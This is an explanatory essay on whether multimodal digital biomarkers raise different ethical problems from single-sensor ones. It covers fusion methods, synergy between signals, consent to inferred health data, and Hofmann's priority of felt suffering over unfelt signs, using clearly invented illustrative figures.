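# The ethics of multimodal digital biomarkers compared with single-sensor biomarkers

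## What a digital biomarker is and how several signals become one score

A digital biomarker is a health indicator that software computes from data collected by phones, watches, home sensors and other devices. A familiar example is the resting heart rate on a fitness watch. Researchers have also tried to recognise Parkinson's disease from a voice recording, depression from a phone's location history and early dementia from the way someone walks. A single-sensor biomarker uses one kind of data, while a multimodal biomarker uses a statistical model to combine two or more kinds into one result. Some ethicists think that combining data creates a new kind of biomarker with its own problems. Whether they are right depends partly on how the data are combined and partly on how a few terms are defined.

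The usual definition of a biomarker comes from *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints* (Biomarkers Definitions Working Group, 2001), the work of a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health. The paper defines a biomarker as any characteristic that researchers can measure objectively and use as a sign of healthy biology, of disease or of the body's response to a treatment. High blood glucose, for example, is a biomarker of diabetes. The paper distinguishes biomarkers from clinical endpoints, which reflect "how a patient feels, functions, or survives".

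The separation had a practical reason. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that doctors had been wrong to assume that a drug that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would also prevent sudden death. A biomarker can also miss a real benefit. In a trial of interferon gamma for an inherited immune disorder, patients had far fewer serious infections even though a laboratory measure of immune-cell function showed no effect. Before today's devices made it easy to combine measurements, the same group suggested that several biomarkers, each covering a different part of a complex disease, might together give a fuller picture than any one of them.

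The term "digital biomarker" came into use in the mid-2010s. *Mapping the ethical landscape of digital biomarkers* (Andreoletti, Haller and colleagues, 2024) traces its first uses to a patch that monitored oxygen levels during sleep and to electrical measurements across the chest in heart patients, both close to ordinary physiology. *From Everyday to Existential* (Haltaufderheide, Funer and colleagues, 2025), an ethical analysis of multimodal biomarkers, reports at least seven commonly cited definitions. The survey it cites, *Definitions of digital biomarkers* (Macias Alonso, Hirt and colleagues, 2024), found 415 medical articles from 2014 to early 2023 with the term in the title or abstract. Only 128 defined it, and they gave 127 different definitions. That count somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the survey treated two definitions as the same only if they matched word for word.

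Definitions of a digital biomarker differ mainly in how much biology they require. *Digital biomarkers* (Vasudevan, Saha and colleagues, 2022), written by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains the agency's definition of a digital biomarker as a "characteristic or set of characteristics" that digital health technologies collect and that indicates a biological process or a response to treatment. The plural deliberately leaves room for a biomarker that draws on several devices. *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials* (Lieberwirth, Mittermaier and Stern, 2026) adopts the European Medicines Agency's definition, which includes behaviour as well as physiology but requires a reliable relationship to an endpoint that researchers have already validated. *Toward terminological clarity in digital biomarker research* (Mangalam and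 Kiyono, 2026) argues that the measurement itself must derive from biology. Under this stricter definition, a continuous glucose monitor qualifies, but location data that correlate with depression should go by another name, such as "digital phenotype".

On that strict reading, many multimodal scores are not biomarkers at all. The ethical debate has to use the broad sense because it is about behavioural scores. A hypothetical case from Vasudevan and colleagues suggests that the label also depends on how a signal is used. When someone taps a phone screen in a set exercise, the timing of the taps is a digital biomarker if it is used to detect an early neurological disorder. The same taps are a clinical outcome assessment, the regulators' term for a measure of how patients feel or function, if they are used to measure what the person's hand can do.

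### Symptoms, signs and modalities

Medicine has long sorted its evidence into three kinds by who can perceive it, and heart failure can produce all three. A symptom is something the patient feels, such as breathlessness on the stairs. A clinical sign is something another person can perceive at the bedside, such as an ankle so swollen that a doctor's thumb leaves a dent. A paraclinical sign is a finding from a test or instrument that neither the patient nor the doctor can perceive unaided. An example is a low ejection fraction, which means that the heart's main chamber pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat, and which is found with an ultrasound scan. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), the glossary that US regulators use, treats symptoms as something only the patient can report.

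Many digital biomarkers produce paraclinical signs, but a finding is not paraclinical just because a device recorded it. If a watch detects a marked slowing of someone's walk, for example, a doctor could have seen the same change without the watch.

A modality is one kind of data, such as movement, heart rhythm, voice or typing. The number of modalities can differ from the number of devices. A score from a single watch can be multimodal, because the watch may hold both an accelerometer, which records movement, and an optical sensor, which shines light into the skin and records the pulse. A phone in the pocket and a band on the ankle that both record acceleration are two devices but one modality. Software can also extract several measures from one modality. Accelerometer data can yield a step count, a walking speed and, with a suitable model, an estimate of when the wearer was asleep. An app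 that shows all three seems to combine a lot of evidence, but all three come from one sensor. Some cases are less clear. A microphone captures both the sound of a voice and the words, for example, and some researchers count those as two modalities. The distinction still holds well enough for most cases.

### From raw signal to action

A hypothetical phone app estimates a person's risk of cognitive decline from walking, speech and typing. The example below follows standard steps using invented numbers.

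The raw signals are long columns of numbers. An accelerometer might record acceleration in three directions fifty times a second, a microphone thousands of values a second, and a keyboard the time of each key press. Software then cleans the data by filtering out background noise, discarding the hours when the phone lay on a table, and lining up the clocks. This involves judgement, because a rule that discards irregular movement as "not walking" may discard the shuffling walk of the people the app is meant to find.

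Next, the software condenses each cleaned signal. Engineers can choose features by hand, such as the variation in time between steps, the length of pauses in speech or the rate of backspacing. Or they can use a neural network to produce a learned representation, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that summarises the recording. The individual numbers may not have a meaning anyone can name.

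Learned representations often come from a foundation model, which developers train on a very large collection of recordings that aren't labeled with diagnoses. They typically hide a stretch of each recording and train the model to fill it in. To do this well, the model has to capture regularities in how people move, sleep or speak. Developers can then reuse the representation by adding a small model for each condition, and a fairly modest number of diagnosed patients may be enough to train it. A foundation model can cover one modality or several.

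Then comes fusion, the combining of modalities, and this is the only step that a single-sensor biomarker lacks. In late fusion each signal first gets a score of its own, and the system joins the scores at the end. Suppose walking yields 0.30, speech 0.60 and typing 0.20, and the system weights them at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

combined score = (0.5 × 0.30) + (0.3 × 0.60) + (0.2 × 0.20) = 0.15 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.37

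Anyone with access to the parts can see that speech contributed most. In early fusion the signals meet inside the model, before any of them has a separate score:

combined score = *f*(walking, speech, typing)

Here *f* is a single function of all the signals together. (Engineers often reserve "early" for joining raw inputs and use "intermediate" for joining learned representations. Both count as early here because the signals are joined before each has its own score.) This lets *f* use relations between signals. For example, some people slow down or stop walking when they have to search for a word. Early fusion can detect that the two happen together, but late fusion cannot do so from a walking score and a speech score that each cover a whole day, because those scores don't preserve the timing. However, early fusion doesn't produce the sum above, so there is no longer a simple way to read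 off what each signal contributed.

Haltaufderheide and colleagues call the output of such systems "inferential data", more commonly known as inferred data. This is information derived statistically from data points that individually have no obvious connection to the health attribute in question. The system estimates a person's risk of decline, for example, even though nobody recorded it and the person never disclosed it.

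The model must be trained against a reference standard, which is the diagnosis, test or questionnaire that supplies the right answer for each person in the training data. Training adjusts the model's internal weights so that its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. A model trained on memory clinics' diagnoses therefore predicts what those clinics diagnose, and it reproduces their habits and omissions. Some measures have a firm standard. Lieberwirth and colleagues give the example of a step-counting algorithm, which a researcher can check against a manual count. For vocal markers of depression, they see no objective biological measure to compare with, only clinical assessment.

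The result is a score, here 0.37, and somebody has to choose the threshold for acting on it. This person would get an alert if the threshold were 0.30 but not if it were 0.50. More sensor data can't settle which threshold is right, because that depends on how bad it is to miss a case compared with alarming a healthy person. A score above the threshold may lead to a notification, a referral, a scan, perhaps a drug, or perhaps nothing. A biomarker that used only one of the three signals would still need a cleaning rule, a reference standard and a threshold, and would still have whatever ethical problems they bring.

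### Walking speed and dementia risk

Walking speed is one of the simplest digital measurements. A person with a sensor on the ankle walks 25 feet, or 7.62 metres. Software uses the accelerometer data to detect footfalls, estimates the length of each step and divides distance by time. A bystander with a stopwatch can check the result. If the walk took six seconds, the speed was 1.27 metres per second, so a software reading of 1.10 is wrong by 0.17 for that person on that walk. (The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group lists this test, with stopwatch or ankle sensors, as a "performance outcome", so in the official US vocabulary it is not a biomarker.) The check is weaker for walking at home, where nobody holds a stopwatch and the floor has rugs on it, but it is still clear what a check would be.

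A walking measurement is harder to interpret when it is used as a sign of something else, such as disease. Andreoletti and colleagues mention variability in walking speed as a possible early marker of Alzheimer's disease, because movement difficulties can appear ten years or more before cognitive ones. The measurement still comes from one accelerometer, but a stopwatch can't show whether Alzheimer's is causing the variability. Mangalam and Kiyono list other possible causes of an irregular walk: damage to the cerebellum or the peripheral nerves, weak muscles, joint pain, fear of falling, and inattention.

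One response is to add signals, in the hope that together they will narrow the possibilities. Powell (2024), in *Walk, talk, think, see and feel*, argued that monitoring one impairment was unlikely to be enough for a condition as complex as dementia, and proposed the name "fingerprint" for fused multimodal data. Tarnanas, Seixas and colleagues (2026), in *Merging multimodal digital biomarkers into “Digital Neuro Fingerprints” for precision neurology*, describe a system they are developing, in which a person works through simulated daily activities on a smartphone while describing each step aloud. The software turns voice, eye movements, gait, sleep, facial cues and typing into probabilities, which the researchers align with an existing biological classification of Alzheimer's disease. That classification is based on the build-up of two proteins in the brain, amyloid and tau, and on signs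 of nerve cell damage. Tarnanas and colleagues would use the score after a blood test and send only uncertain cases for confirmatory testing, such as a brain scan or a spinal fluid sample.

This is a proposal, and the two patient profiles that illustrate it are hypothetical. Each profile is a grid of percentages. According to the caption, a cell marked "1.13%" means a 13 percent probability of moving to the next stage within one month, though most people would read it as roughly one chance in ninety. The caption also describes the figures in the cells as a measure of the model's uncertainty, and says that stage-progression values should be read as a risk of hospitalisation. Progression probability, model uncertainty and hospitalisation risk are three different quantities. A similar confusion over walking speed would be easy to catch, because anyone can check walking speed with a stopwatch.

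A scan can check parts of the score, such as whether amyloid is present. Testing the forecast requires a group. Among a hundred people given a 13 percent risk for the month, about thirteen should progress. A person who receives that result can't find out whether it was right about them, because both staying well and declining are consistent with a 13 percent risk.

*Redefining and Validating Digital Biomarkers as Fluid, Dynamic Multi-Dimensional Digital Signal Patterns* (Au, Kolachalama and Paschalidis, 2022) goes further and proposes letting the signals that make up a biomarker change over time. In its example of a memory biomarker, the evidence one month is repeated trips to a single place, fewer places visited and trouble finding words in company. The next month it is a lot of walking about the house, a narrower vocabulary at home and a dash towards the stove. Au and colleagues expect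 the exact mixture never to recur, but they still expect the overall trajectory to predict well. If the mixture never recurs, a doctor could not ask whether "the same" measurement had gone up.

### Inputs, inference and breadth

Walking speed and a dementia fingerprint differ in at least three ways: how many modalities go in, how far the conclusion is from what the sensors recorded, and how many conditions the output covers. Comparing only these two makes multimodality look like the whole difference, but other examples differ in some of these ways and not others.

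| Measure | Modalities | Distance of the inference | Breadth of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed from an ankle sensor | One | Short; a stopwatch can check it | One quantity |
| Heart rate from a watch that corrects for arm movement | Two | Short; a chest electrocardiogram can check it | One quantity |
| "ECG age" | One | Long | One general index |
| Digital Neuro Fingerprint | Six | Long | One family of diseases |
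| Foundation model of movement data alone | One | Long | Potentially many conditions |

The heart-rate row shows a routine use of two sensors. Arm movement disturbs a watch's optical signal, so the watch can use its accelerometer to subtract the disturbance. The result is a multimodal biomarker by the definition above, but it raises little ethical concern. "ECG age" is the reverse case, because it uses only one modality but no instrument can measure it directly. A model estimates how old a person's heart appears from its electrical trace alone. *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care*, a review of heart monitoring, places ECG age among the indices that AI infers, separate from directly measured signals such as the trace itself.

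The number of diseases a biomarker covers also varies independently of the number of data types it uses. The fingerprint combines six kinds of data but covers only dementia, whereas a foundation model of wrist movement could provide input to a separate small model for each of dozens of diseases.

In practice, the number of signals, the distance of the inference and the number of conditions tend to rise together. Developers who attempt a distant inference look for more signals to support it, and once they have a rich representation, adding another condition takes little extra work. That may be why people so often discuss the three as one thing. Haltaufderheide and colleagues say that multimodal biomarkers expand the older concept in variability, complexity and abstraction. They use "variability" for the range of input data types and "abstraction" for the distance from the body and from perceptible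 symptoms. "ECG age" is highly abstract even though it uses only one type of data.

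## The conceptual argument that combining signals changes the ethics

Haltaufderheide and colleagues, a group of medical ethicists in Potsdam and Tübingen, published their argument in November 2025. They start from variability, complexity and abstraction, then make claims about what health is, which facts bear on it, and what makes a biomarker valid. They conclude with demands on researchers who study multimodal biomarkers. Their paper is a conceptual analysis with no data of its own, so the way to test it is to ask whether each step depends on having several signals or would also work with one signal and a good model.

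### The steps of the argument

Haltaufderheide and colleagues use the term variability to cover both the range of sensors in multimodal biomarkers and the inclusion of behaviour and people's own reports, which researchers still dispute counting as biomarkers. Mixing these data adds complexity, because developers need machine learning to work out how the parts depend on one another, and the algorithms carry their own assumptions. It also increases abstraction, the distance from the body and from what anyone can perceive, since on this account some kinds of data are "insignificant in isolation" and matter only when a model combines them with others.

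From this the ethicists infer an ontological shift, a change in what health is. They link it to datafication, the turning of bodily, behavioural and social life into digital data that people can compute with and act on. Datafication is more than counting because its purpose is to produce valuable information, often information worth money. A traditional biomarker such as blood glucose corresponds to something in the body. With multimodal biomarkers, they write, health and disease become "statistical constellations of data points". The hypothetical phone user's combined score of 0.37 for cognitive decline does not measure the amount of any particular thing.

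The companion claim is that combining signals causes an epistemic shift, a change in what counts as knowledge about health. Typing speed, previously just a fact about typing, becomes a health fact once a model connects it with dementia, and other people may then expect the typist to do something about it. Haltaufderheide and colleagues call this recontextualisation and argue that health relevance "is no longer discovered, it is constructed through linkage".

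If linkage makes data relevant, it matters who does the linking and with whose data. Somebody decides what to record, whom to include, which variations to treat as noise and how to process the rest, and those decisions limit what the biomarker can represent. The ethicists conclude that validity and reliability are not purely technical properties. They also see a growing imbalance of knowledge, because people don't know what others could infer from their data or who has already done so. Data such as a person's bedtime may seem too trivial to protect, even when the inferences drawn from it plainly deserve protection. Controlling who receives the data then matters less than controlling what they do with it. The paper's later points about preventive medicine and about shifting responsibility for health onto individuals build on these steps.

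### Two signals that are informative only as a pair

Simple arithmetic is enough to explain how data can be insignificant alone but significant together. Suppose developers record whether each of 400 people has begun typing more slowly and whether each has begun going to bed later. Half the people show each change, and the two changes are independent, so each of the four combinations contains 100 people. The table gives the number in each group who later develop an illness. All the figures are invented.

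| | Later bedtime | Same bedtime | Everyone in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing slowed | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Typing unchanged | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Everyone in the column | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

Learning only that a person's typing has slowed does not change their risk of the illness, which stays at 20 percent. The same is true of bedtime alone. But knowing both signals separates people into a group with a 10 percent risk, where the signals agree, and a group with a 30 percent risk, where they differ. The AUROC, a common measure of how well a score ranks people by risk, runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect ranking. Here it is 0.5 for either signal alone and about 0.66 for the pair.

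Late fusion would miss this pattern because the typing and bedtime scores would each be 20 percent for everybody, and any weighted average of 20 and 20 is 20. Only early fusion can detect the pattern, and only if the model does more than add the signals.

Information theorists call this synergy. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey of multimodal machine learning, sets out a standard way of dividing up what two signals X₁ and X₂ jointly reveal about an outcome Y:

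I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundant information, which either signal would supply alone. U₁ and U₂ are the information that only one signal carries, and S is the synergy, which is available only to someone who observes both. In the invented example, R, U₁ and U₂ are all zero. The synergy is about 0.047 bits, compared with 0.72 bits of initial uncertainty, so even observing both signals leaves most of the uncertainty unresolved.

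A possible medical case comes from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026), in *BioSync*, who built a small fusion model for wearable devices. They suggest that a heart-rhythm pattern that may only reflect exertion can be a sign of neurodegeneration if the brain's electrical activity has also become less complex and the person's sleep is broken. Much of their testing used simulated people. When they made the outcome depend on interactions between signals, their model's interaction component raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.043 over a standard additive model. When a single underlying severity drove all the signals, the full model gained between 0.001 and 0.011. Synergy of this kind is therefore possible, but combining signals doesn't guarantee it.

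Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues give another reason to combine signals besides synergy. Several sensors may each give a noisy reading of the same underlying state, and averaging two equally noisy readings with independent errors halves the variance of the error. The combined score is more accurate, but the information is largely redundant, and each signal alone already revealed something about the person's state.

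The difference matters for consent. Suppose a keyboard company collects typing data and a sleep app collects bedtimes, and each asks permission separately. A careful user asks each company whether typing speed or bedtimes alone reveal anything about the risk of this illness, is correctly told no, and agrees to both. If somebody later joins the two sets of records, they reveal the user's risk, even though nobody lied and the user understood both forms. This can happen because what a data stream reveals depends on what other data the recipient already has. The bedtimes move the risk estimate from 20 percent to 10 or 30 percent for someone who holds the typing data, but don't change it for anyone else.

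Synergy, however, makes refusal more effective. Because neither signal is informative alone, a user can block the inference completely by withholding either one, whereas withholding one of two redundant signals would make little difference. This gives a good deal of control to users who know about the synergy, but hardly any users will know about it.

*Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, a 2026 systematic review, recommends a popular safeguard, which is to collect only streams with clear, demonstrated clinical value. Synergy also complicates this rule, because a developer who applied it to typing and bedtimes separately would drop both and lose a useful pair. But if developers could keep any stream that might be useful in some combination, they could keep everything, since twenty streams form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. It would be better to apply the rule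 to sets of streams, so that developers may keep only those sets that have proved their value. This is compatible with the hope expressed in the review that the field will converge on a small, purpose-driven subset of markers.

### Inference from a single stream

An obvious remedy is to ask people for consent to the inference as well as to the use of their data. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) recommend separate consent for each in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*. In their study, 465 people in the United States installed an app that read part of their contacts, calendar and photos, along with their current location. Large language models used this data to guess sensitive facts about each participant, who then saw five of the guesses. About 8.5 percent of the guesses shown concerned medical conditions and another 2.6 percent mental health. One participant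 confirmed a guess that they had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and took a specific drug for it.

The system drew its initial inferences from each type of data separately, and a later stage only picked out the most promising ones, so a calendar could reveal a diagnosis without being combined with photos. Participants rated 49 percent of the inferences accurate and another 17 percent somewhat accurate. After seeing them, participants were less comfortable sharing each type of data, especially photos. Radway and colleagues acknowledge that some may have given the answer the researchers seemed to want. A calendar entry containing the word "ultrasound" is also closer to a plain disclosure than a typing rhythm is. For subtler sources, *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) cites earlier work that infers health status from keystrokes, wearables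 or sensors in a building.

So a single stream can defeat consent when people don't foresee what it reveals. It can also contain the same interaction that seemed to need two streams. Three hundred steps at noon are probably a walk to lunch, but at 3 a.m. they might be a night shift, a crying baby or restless pacing. The table above could keep all its numbers and use data from one accelerometer if the rows recorded whether people took fewer steps than usual at noon and the columns whether they took more than usual at 3 a.m. People who show both changes may simply have started working nights, and people who show neither are living as before. The higher risk belongs to those who show only one change.

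Step counts combined with time of day are still single-sensor data, because practically every sensor reading carries a time. If the time counted as a modality, nearly all digital biomarkers would be multimodal, leaving few single-sensor ones to compare them with.

Asking for consent to each stream separately doesn't cover the interaction in the step data, because there is only one stream. But the step-counter company holds both halves of the pattern, so it could find out what they show together and tell its users before they agree. The keyboard company and the sleep app can't do that, because each holds only one half, which means nothing alone. Their problem arises because two organisations collected the data separately and somebody joined them afterwards. Two companies that hold the same person's daytime and night-time steps have the same problem, while a multimodal watch that records pulse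 and movement for one company needn't have it.

Even stream-by-stream consent would improve on what many people get. *Bad Diagnosis* (2026), an analysis of more than 10,000 health apps on the Google Play Store, found that nearly 93 percent gave users no consent form. About 69 percent asked for at least one permission unrelated to the app's stated purpose.

### Which steps need several modalities

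Haltaufderheide and colleagues sum up the change as one "from single-modality observation to multimodal inference". That phrase describes two changes, adding modalities and moving from observation to inference, and each can happen without the other. The two-sensor heart-rate watch combines modalities but still only observes, while "ECG age" is an inference from a single modality. Most of the argument rests on the move to inference.

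| Step in the argument | Does it need several modalities? | A case with one modality |
|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers draw on more kinds of data | Yes, by definition | None |
| Processing becomes complex | No | A neural network that reads raw movement data |
| Results lie beyond what anyone perceives | No | "ECG age" |
| Health becomes a pattern in data | No | A depression score from phone location |
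| Everyday data become health data | No | Typing speed as a sign of dementia |
| Data gain meaning only in combination | No, but extra modalities add opportunities | Steps at noon and at 3 a.m. |
| Validity depends on social choices | No | A cleaning rule that discards a shuffling walk |

The ontological step is also ambiguous. On a modest reading, doctors and companies increasingly represent health as a pattern in data, which is true but doesn't change what health is. On a bolder reading, the pattern replaces the disease, so that having the signature is what it means to be ill. This happened with high blood pressure long before smartphones, and it took only one sensor. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, but doctors define it by a reading from an inflatable cuff, and people take tablets for it every day. Most multimodal scores haven't replaced the disease in this way, because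 developers still train them against conventional diagnoses. The bolder reading would begin to fit if doctors came to trust a score over the diagnosis it was trained on.

"Linkage" in the epistemic step is also ambiguous. It can mean connecting a stream with an illness or connecting streams with each other. Typing becomes health data through the first kind of linkage when a researcher compares typists with and without a diagnosis, which requires no other signal. Only the second kind requires several streams. The claim that relevance is constructed and no longer discovered also seems too strong. In the invented example, the group at 30 percent would fall ill at that rate whether or not anyone had joined the records. People do construct the importance of the finding, including who hears about it and what they then expect of the person concerned.

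The claim about validity holds for much simpler devices. Andreoletti and colleagues describe a project to encourage physical activity among refugee women, in which a researcher handed out wrist-worn accelerometers and explained how to use them. A week later the devices had recorded nothing because the women had not worn them. Wearing such technology on the wrist was taboo and would have drawn unwanted attention. Even with a single sensor, the unexamined assumption that the women would wear it on their wrists excluded the whole group from the data.

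Adding signals multiplies these choices, because each stream needs its own rule for discarding data, and someone has to decide how to combine the streams. It can also exclude more people. If nine people in ten can supply each of four streams, and the gaps are unrelated, only about 66 percent can supply all four. But once researchers have chosen a population, an outcome and a time span, they can still be wrong about whether the score predicts that outcome in those people, so validity isn't just a matter of social agreement.

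Haltaufderheide and colleagues concede part of this. They write that the blurring of clinical and everyday life is "not unique" to multimodal biomarkers, which "amplify this effect". This claim about degree is reasonable, but they don't say how large the amplification is or at what point it would call for different rules. A better model of a single signal could amplify the effect in much the same way. Twenty-four hourly step counts form 276 pairs, more than the twenty separate streams mentioned earlier can form.

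### The view that little of this is new

The main opposing view predates the argument that combining signals changes the ethics. For a 2024 scoping review, a survey of what a body of literature discusses, Andreoletti and colleagues searched three databases for work published from 2007 to 2022 on the ethics of digital biomarkers. They found 687 results and kept 13 papers after screening. All 13 discussed privacy and security. Six discussed informed consent, six validation, five equity, and three stigma and the detection of incurable disease.

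The reviewers sorted these concerns into two groups. Some come from the digital infrastructure that developers need to build, test and run a biomarker, and the reviewers concluded that these are "not fundamentally distinct" from the concerns that digital health raises in general. Others come from particular uses and vary widely. For example, detecting a neurodegenerative disease years early raises questions that detecting pneumonia does not. On this view, an ethicist should consider the purpose of a score before the number of sensors used to produce it.

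That is sensible advice, but the review is weak evidence that combining signals changes nothing. It wasn't designed to compare single-signal biomarkers with multi-signal ones. Most of the 13 papers mentioned ethical concerns only briefly or listed them, and the reviewers deliberately excluded the separate literature on digital phenotyping, which contains much of the discussion of behavioural data. The reviewers themselves suspect that concerns specific to digital biomarkers "may remain largely concealed", partly because researchers use the terms so loosely. Haltaufderheide and colleagues cite the same review to support their statement that the ethics of multimodal biomarkers has had little attention.

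One of the review's findings supports the view that combining signals changes the ethics. Citing one of its 13 papers, the review reports that combining datasets makes it easier to identify the people in them, and that recording several types of data at once makes it easier still. If one person in a hundred shares someone's walking pattern, one in a hundred shares their sleep schedule, and the two are unrelated, then only one in ten thousand shares both, or five people in a town of 50,000. The risk of identification grows with every added signal, even if the signals reveal nothing about health. But the difference is again one of degree, because the review also reports that location or movement data alone can often identify people.

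No direct reply to Haltaufderheide and colleagues seems to have appeared in 2026. Other recent work on studies with several kinds of data mostly describes familiar problems. In *Ethical considerations in digital biomarker adoption*, Brem, Poon and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from RADAR-AD, a study of Alzheimer's disease in which 237 people used phone apps, wearables and home sensors for up to eight weeks. The difficulties were explaining the data collection to large numbers of participants, keeping the burden on them tolerable, helping them without controlling them, giving them feedback, and making the results useful after the funding ended. A study with one wristband would face the same difficulties, though in a milder form. However, these difficulties come from running a study with willing participants, so we can learn little from them about what happens when a company draws conclusions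 its users never expected.

*Ethical challenges in biomarker research and precision medicine*, an interview study about multimodal biomarker research on eczema and psoriasis, comes closer to that. Interviewees worried about consent because AI and large datasets produce more incidental findings (results that nobody was looking for). The typing and bedtime records raise the same problem, since a consent form can't list a conclusion that nobody has thought of yet. But the use of AI and the size of datasets can both grow without adding a new kind of signal.

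### Three questions and a social experiment

Haltaufderheide and colleagues want researchers to answer three questions before developing a multimodal biomarker: why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inferences should matter for good medicine, and whether the biomarker is valid and reliable enough to do what its developers intend.

The typing and bedtime score would raise some problems under each of these questions. The data came from people who wanted a keyboard and a sleep diary, and each company had truthfully told them that its data revealed nothing about the illness. On the question of good medicine, the ethicists follow the philosopher Bjørn Hofmann in giving pain and suffering priority over signs that nobody feels, and present states priority over future ones. Exceptions are possible, but whoever wants one has to justify it, so a developer would have to say what a person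 at 30 percent risk could do that a person at 20 percent could not. On the last question, even if the score were perfectly accurate about groups, 70 of every 100 people it flags would never develop the illness.

These questions are just as useful for a biomarker that uses only step counts. They are easy to answer for the heart-rate watch, even though it has two sensors. In effect, they identify cases where people who feel well are subject to inferences far removed from what the sensors measure.

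Since nobody can answer such questions fully in advance, the ethicists also propose treating this research as a social experiment. They argue that introducing the technology in effect turns part of society into a laboratory, so researchers should introduce it gradually, under oversight, and monitor what happens. Researchers should also decide beforehand how they would identify, correct or halt a harmful development. Two of the ethicists had already proposed this framing for foundation models in medicine.

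The idea has a longer history in the ethics of engineering, and *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) develops it in more detail. Van de Poel starts from David Collingridge's dilemma. People can still change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do to society. By the time they know, it is often too well established to change. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of operating it, so Google Glass was experimental but a new bridge of a known design is not. By that test, a new single-sensor biomarker can be more experimental than an old multimodal one.

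His reasons for doubting individual consent fit health inferences fairly well. It may be impossible to find everyone a technology affects. Requiring everyone's agreement would give each person a veto, however great the benefit to others. And the information a rational person would need may not exist yet. Someone who agrees to share their typing data before anyone has compared it with bedtimes is in this position.

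Van de Poel lists sixteen conditions to replace reliance on consent alone. Among them, a democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment, participants should be able to influence it and leave it, vulnerable people should have extra protection, and those running it should scale it up slowly and be willing to stop. The right to leave is harder to honour for an inference than for a drug trial, because a company that has already worked out a user's risk will still know it after the user stops sharing bedtimes. Van de Poel's last condition covers such cases: harm should be reversible, and where it isn't, the people harmed should receive compensation, though they would first need to find out that the inference had been made.

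## The moral weight of signs that nobody feels

Haltaufderheide and colleagues take the priority they give to pain over unfelt signs from *Managing the moral expansion of medicine* (2022), by the philosopher of medicine Bjørn Hofmann. Hofmann was writing about why medicine keeps growing even where the growth does harm, not about phones or watches. A classification from 1768 listed 2,400 diseases, and the current international one has more than 55,000 codes. Doctors have started several campaigns against unnecessary tests and treatments, but the problems persist. Hofmann suspects that critics have paid too much attention to the effects of the growth and too little to its moral source, the wish to do more good.

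### Three expansions and four failed limits

Hofmann says medicine has always had a moral imperative to help people, and that for millennia this meant people in pain. He argues that the imperative has since expanded in three directions.

One way medicine has expanded is from things people experience, such as pain, to things nobody experiences, such as paraclinical signs and risk factors. Doctors now use names like "pre-diabetes" for conditions that cause no discomfort. Hofmann thinks medicine is better at detecting such precursors than at predicting which of them will matter, yet people tend to assume that doctors should deal with whatever they find. The expansion also means that doctors, who could wait for people in pain to come to them, have to approach people with unfelt signs and tell them that they need help.

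The duty to relieve suffering has also expanded from present suffering to suffering that may come later. Setting a broken wrist hurts, but the benefit comes the same afternoon. Prevention can cause anxiety and side effects right away, while its benefit may come years later or not at all.

The last expansion is from relieving harm to promoting wellbeing. The World Health Organization defines health as "a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being", a standard that hardly anyone meets for long. Hofmann doubts that happiness should be medicine's main goal while so many people are in pain. He also worries that politicians will leave their own responsibilities to doctors.

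The three expansions overlap, as Hofmann acknowledges. People do not feel pre-diabetes, for example, and the diagnosis concerns their future health. A phone app that detects slower typing, warns of dementia in ten years and suggests habits for "optimal brain health" would involve all three.

Hofmann considers four traditional ways of limiting medicine's expansion and rejects each. Doctors could keep to medicine's basic concepts by treating disease and leaving enhancement alone, but the concept of disease has itself expanded, and vaccines are hard to classify as either treatment or enhancement. They could follow medicine's ethos, meaning its working values, but those are diverse and changing too. They could keep to its goals, but a well-known list of these includes preventing disease and avoiding premature death, and a cancer screening programme can pursue both while giving many people treatment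 they never needed. Or they could ask whether an expansion makes medicine better. Hofmann thinks this is the right question, but people disagree about what makes a life better, so asking it resolves little without further argument.

Hofmann bases that argument on two asymmetries. The first is that we usually know less about the future than about the present, so we can be surer of doing good when we relieve suffering that already exists. The second is that harms weigh more than benefits. For this he cites the philosopher Knut Erik Tranøy, who held that notions like pain and disease are more definite than pleasure and health and have a different moral weight. He also cites negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering comes before increasing happiness. Together the asymmetries produce a moral gradient, with present pain at the top and future happiness at the bottom.

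Hofmann recognises that critics might deny that overdiagnosis or health anxiety is as common or as bad as he thinks, or might accept these harms for the sake of much larger benefits. He replies that someone would still have to show that the benefits are larger. Critics might also reject either asymmetry, and Hofmann concedes that he has only suggested possible grounds for the asymmetries, without fully defending them.

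### A burden of proof

The two grounds support less than they seem to when applied to a dementia score. The first, the asymmetry between harm and wellbeing, is irrelevant because dementia is a harm. The second, uncertainty about the future, varies from case to case. Hofmann says that his principle "is epistemic, and not temporal", so an uncertain benefit today has no priority over an equally uncertain one in ten years.

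If a treatment cuts the risk by a third in the invented group of 100 people, whose risk was estimated at 30 percent from their typing and bedtimes, ten people avoid the illness, twenty get it anyway, and seventy take the treatment although they would have stayed well. The figure of ten already allows for the uncertainty about who would fall ill. Discounting those ten again because their suffering lies in the future would count the same uncertainty twice.

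Neither ground shows that a sign matters less just because nobody feels it. An unfelt sign matters because of the suffering it predicts, so its importance depends on how well it predicts that suffering and whether anyone can change the outcome.

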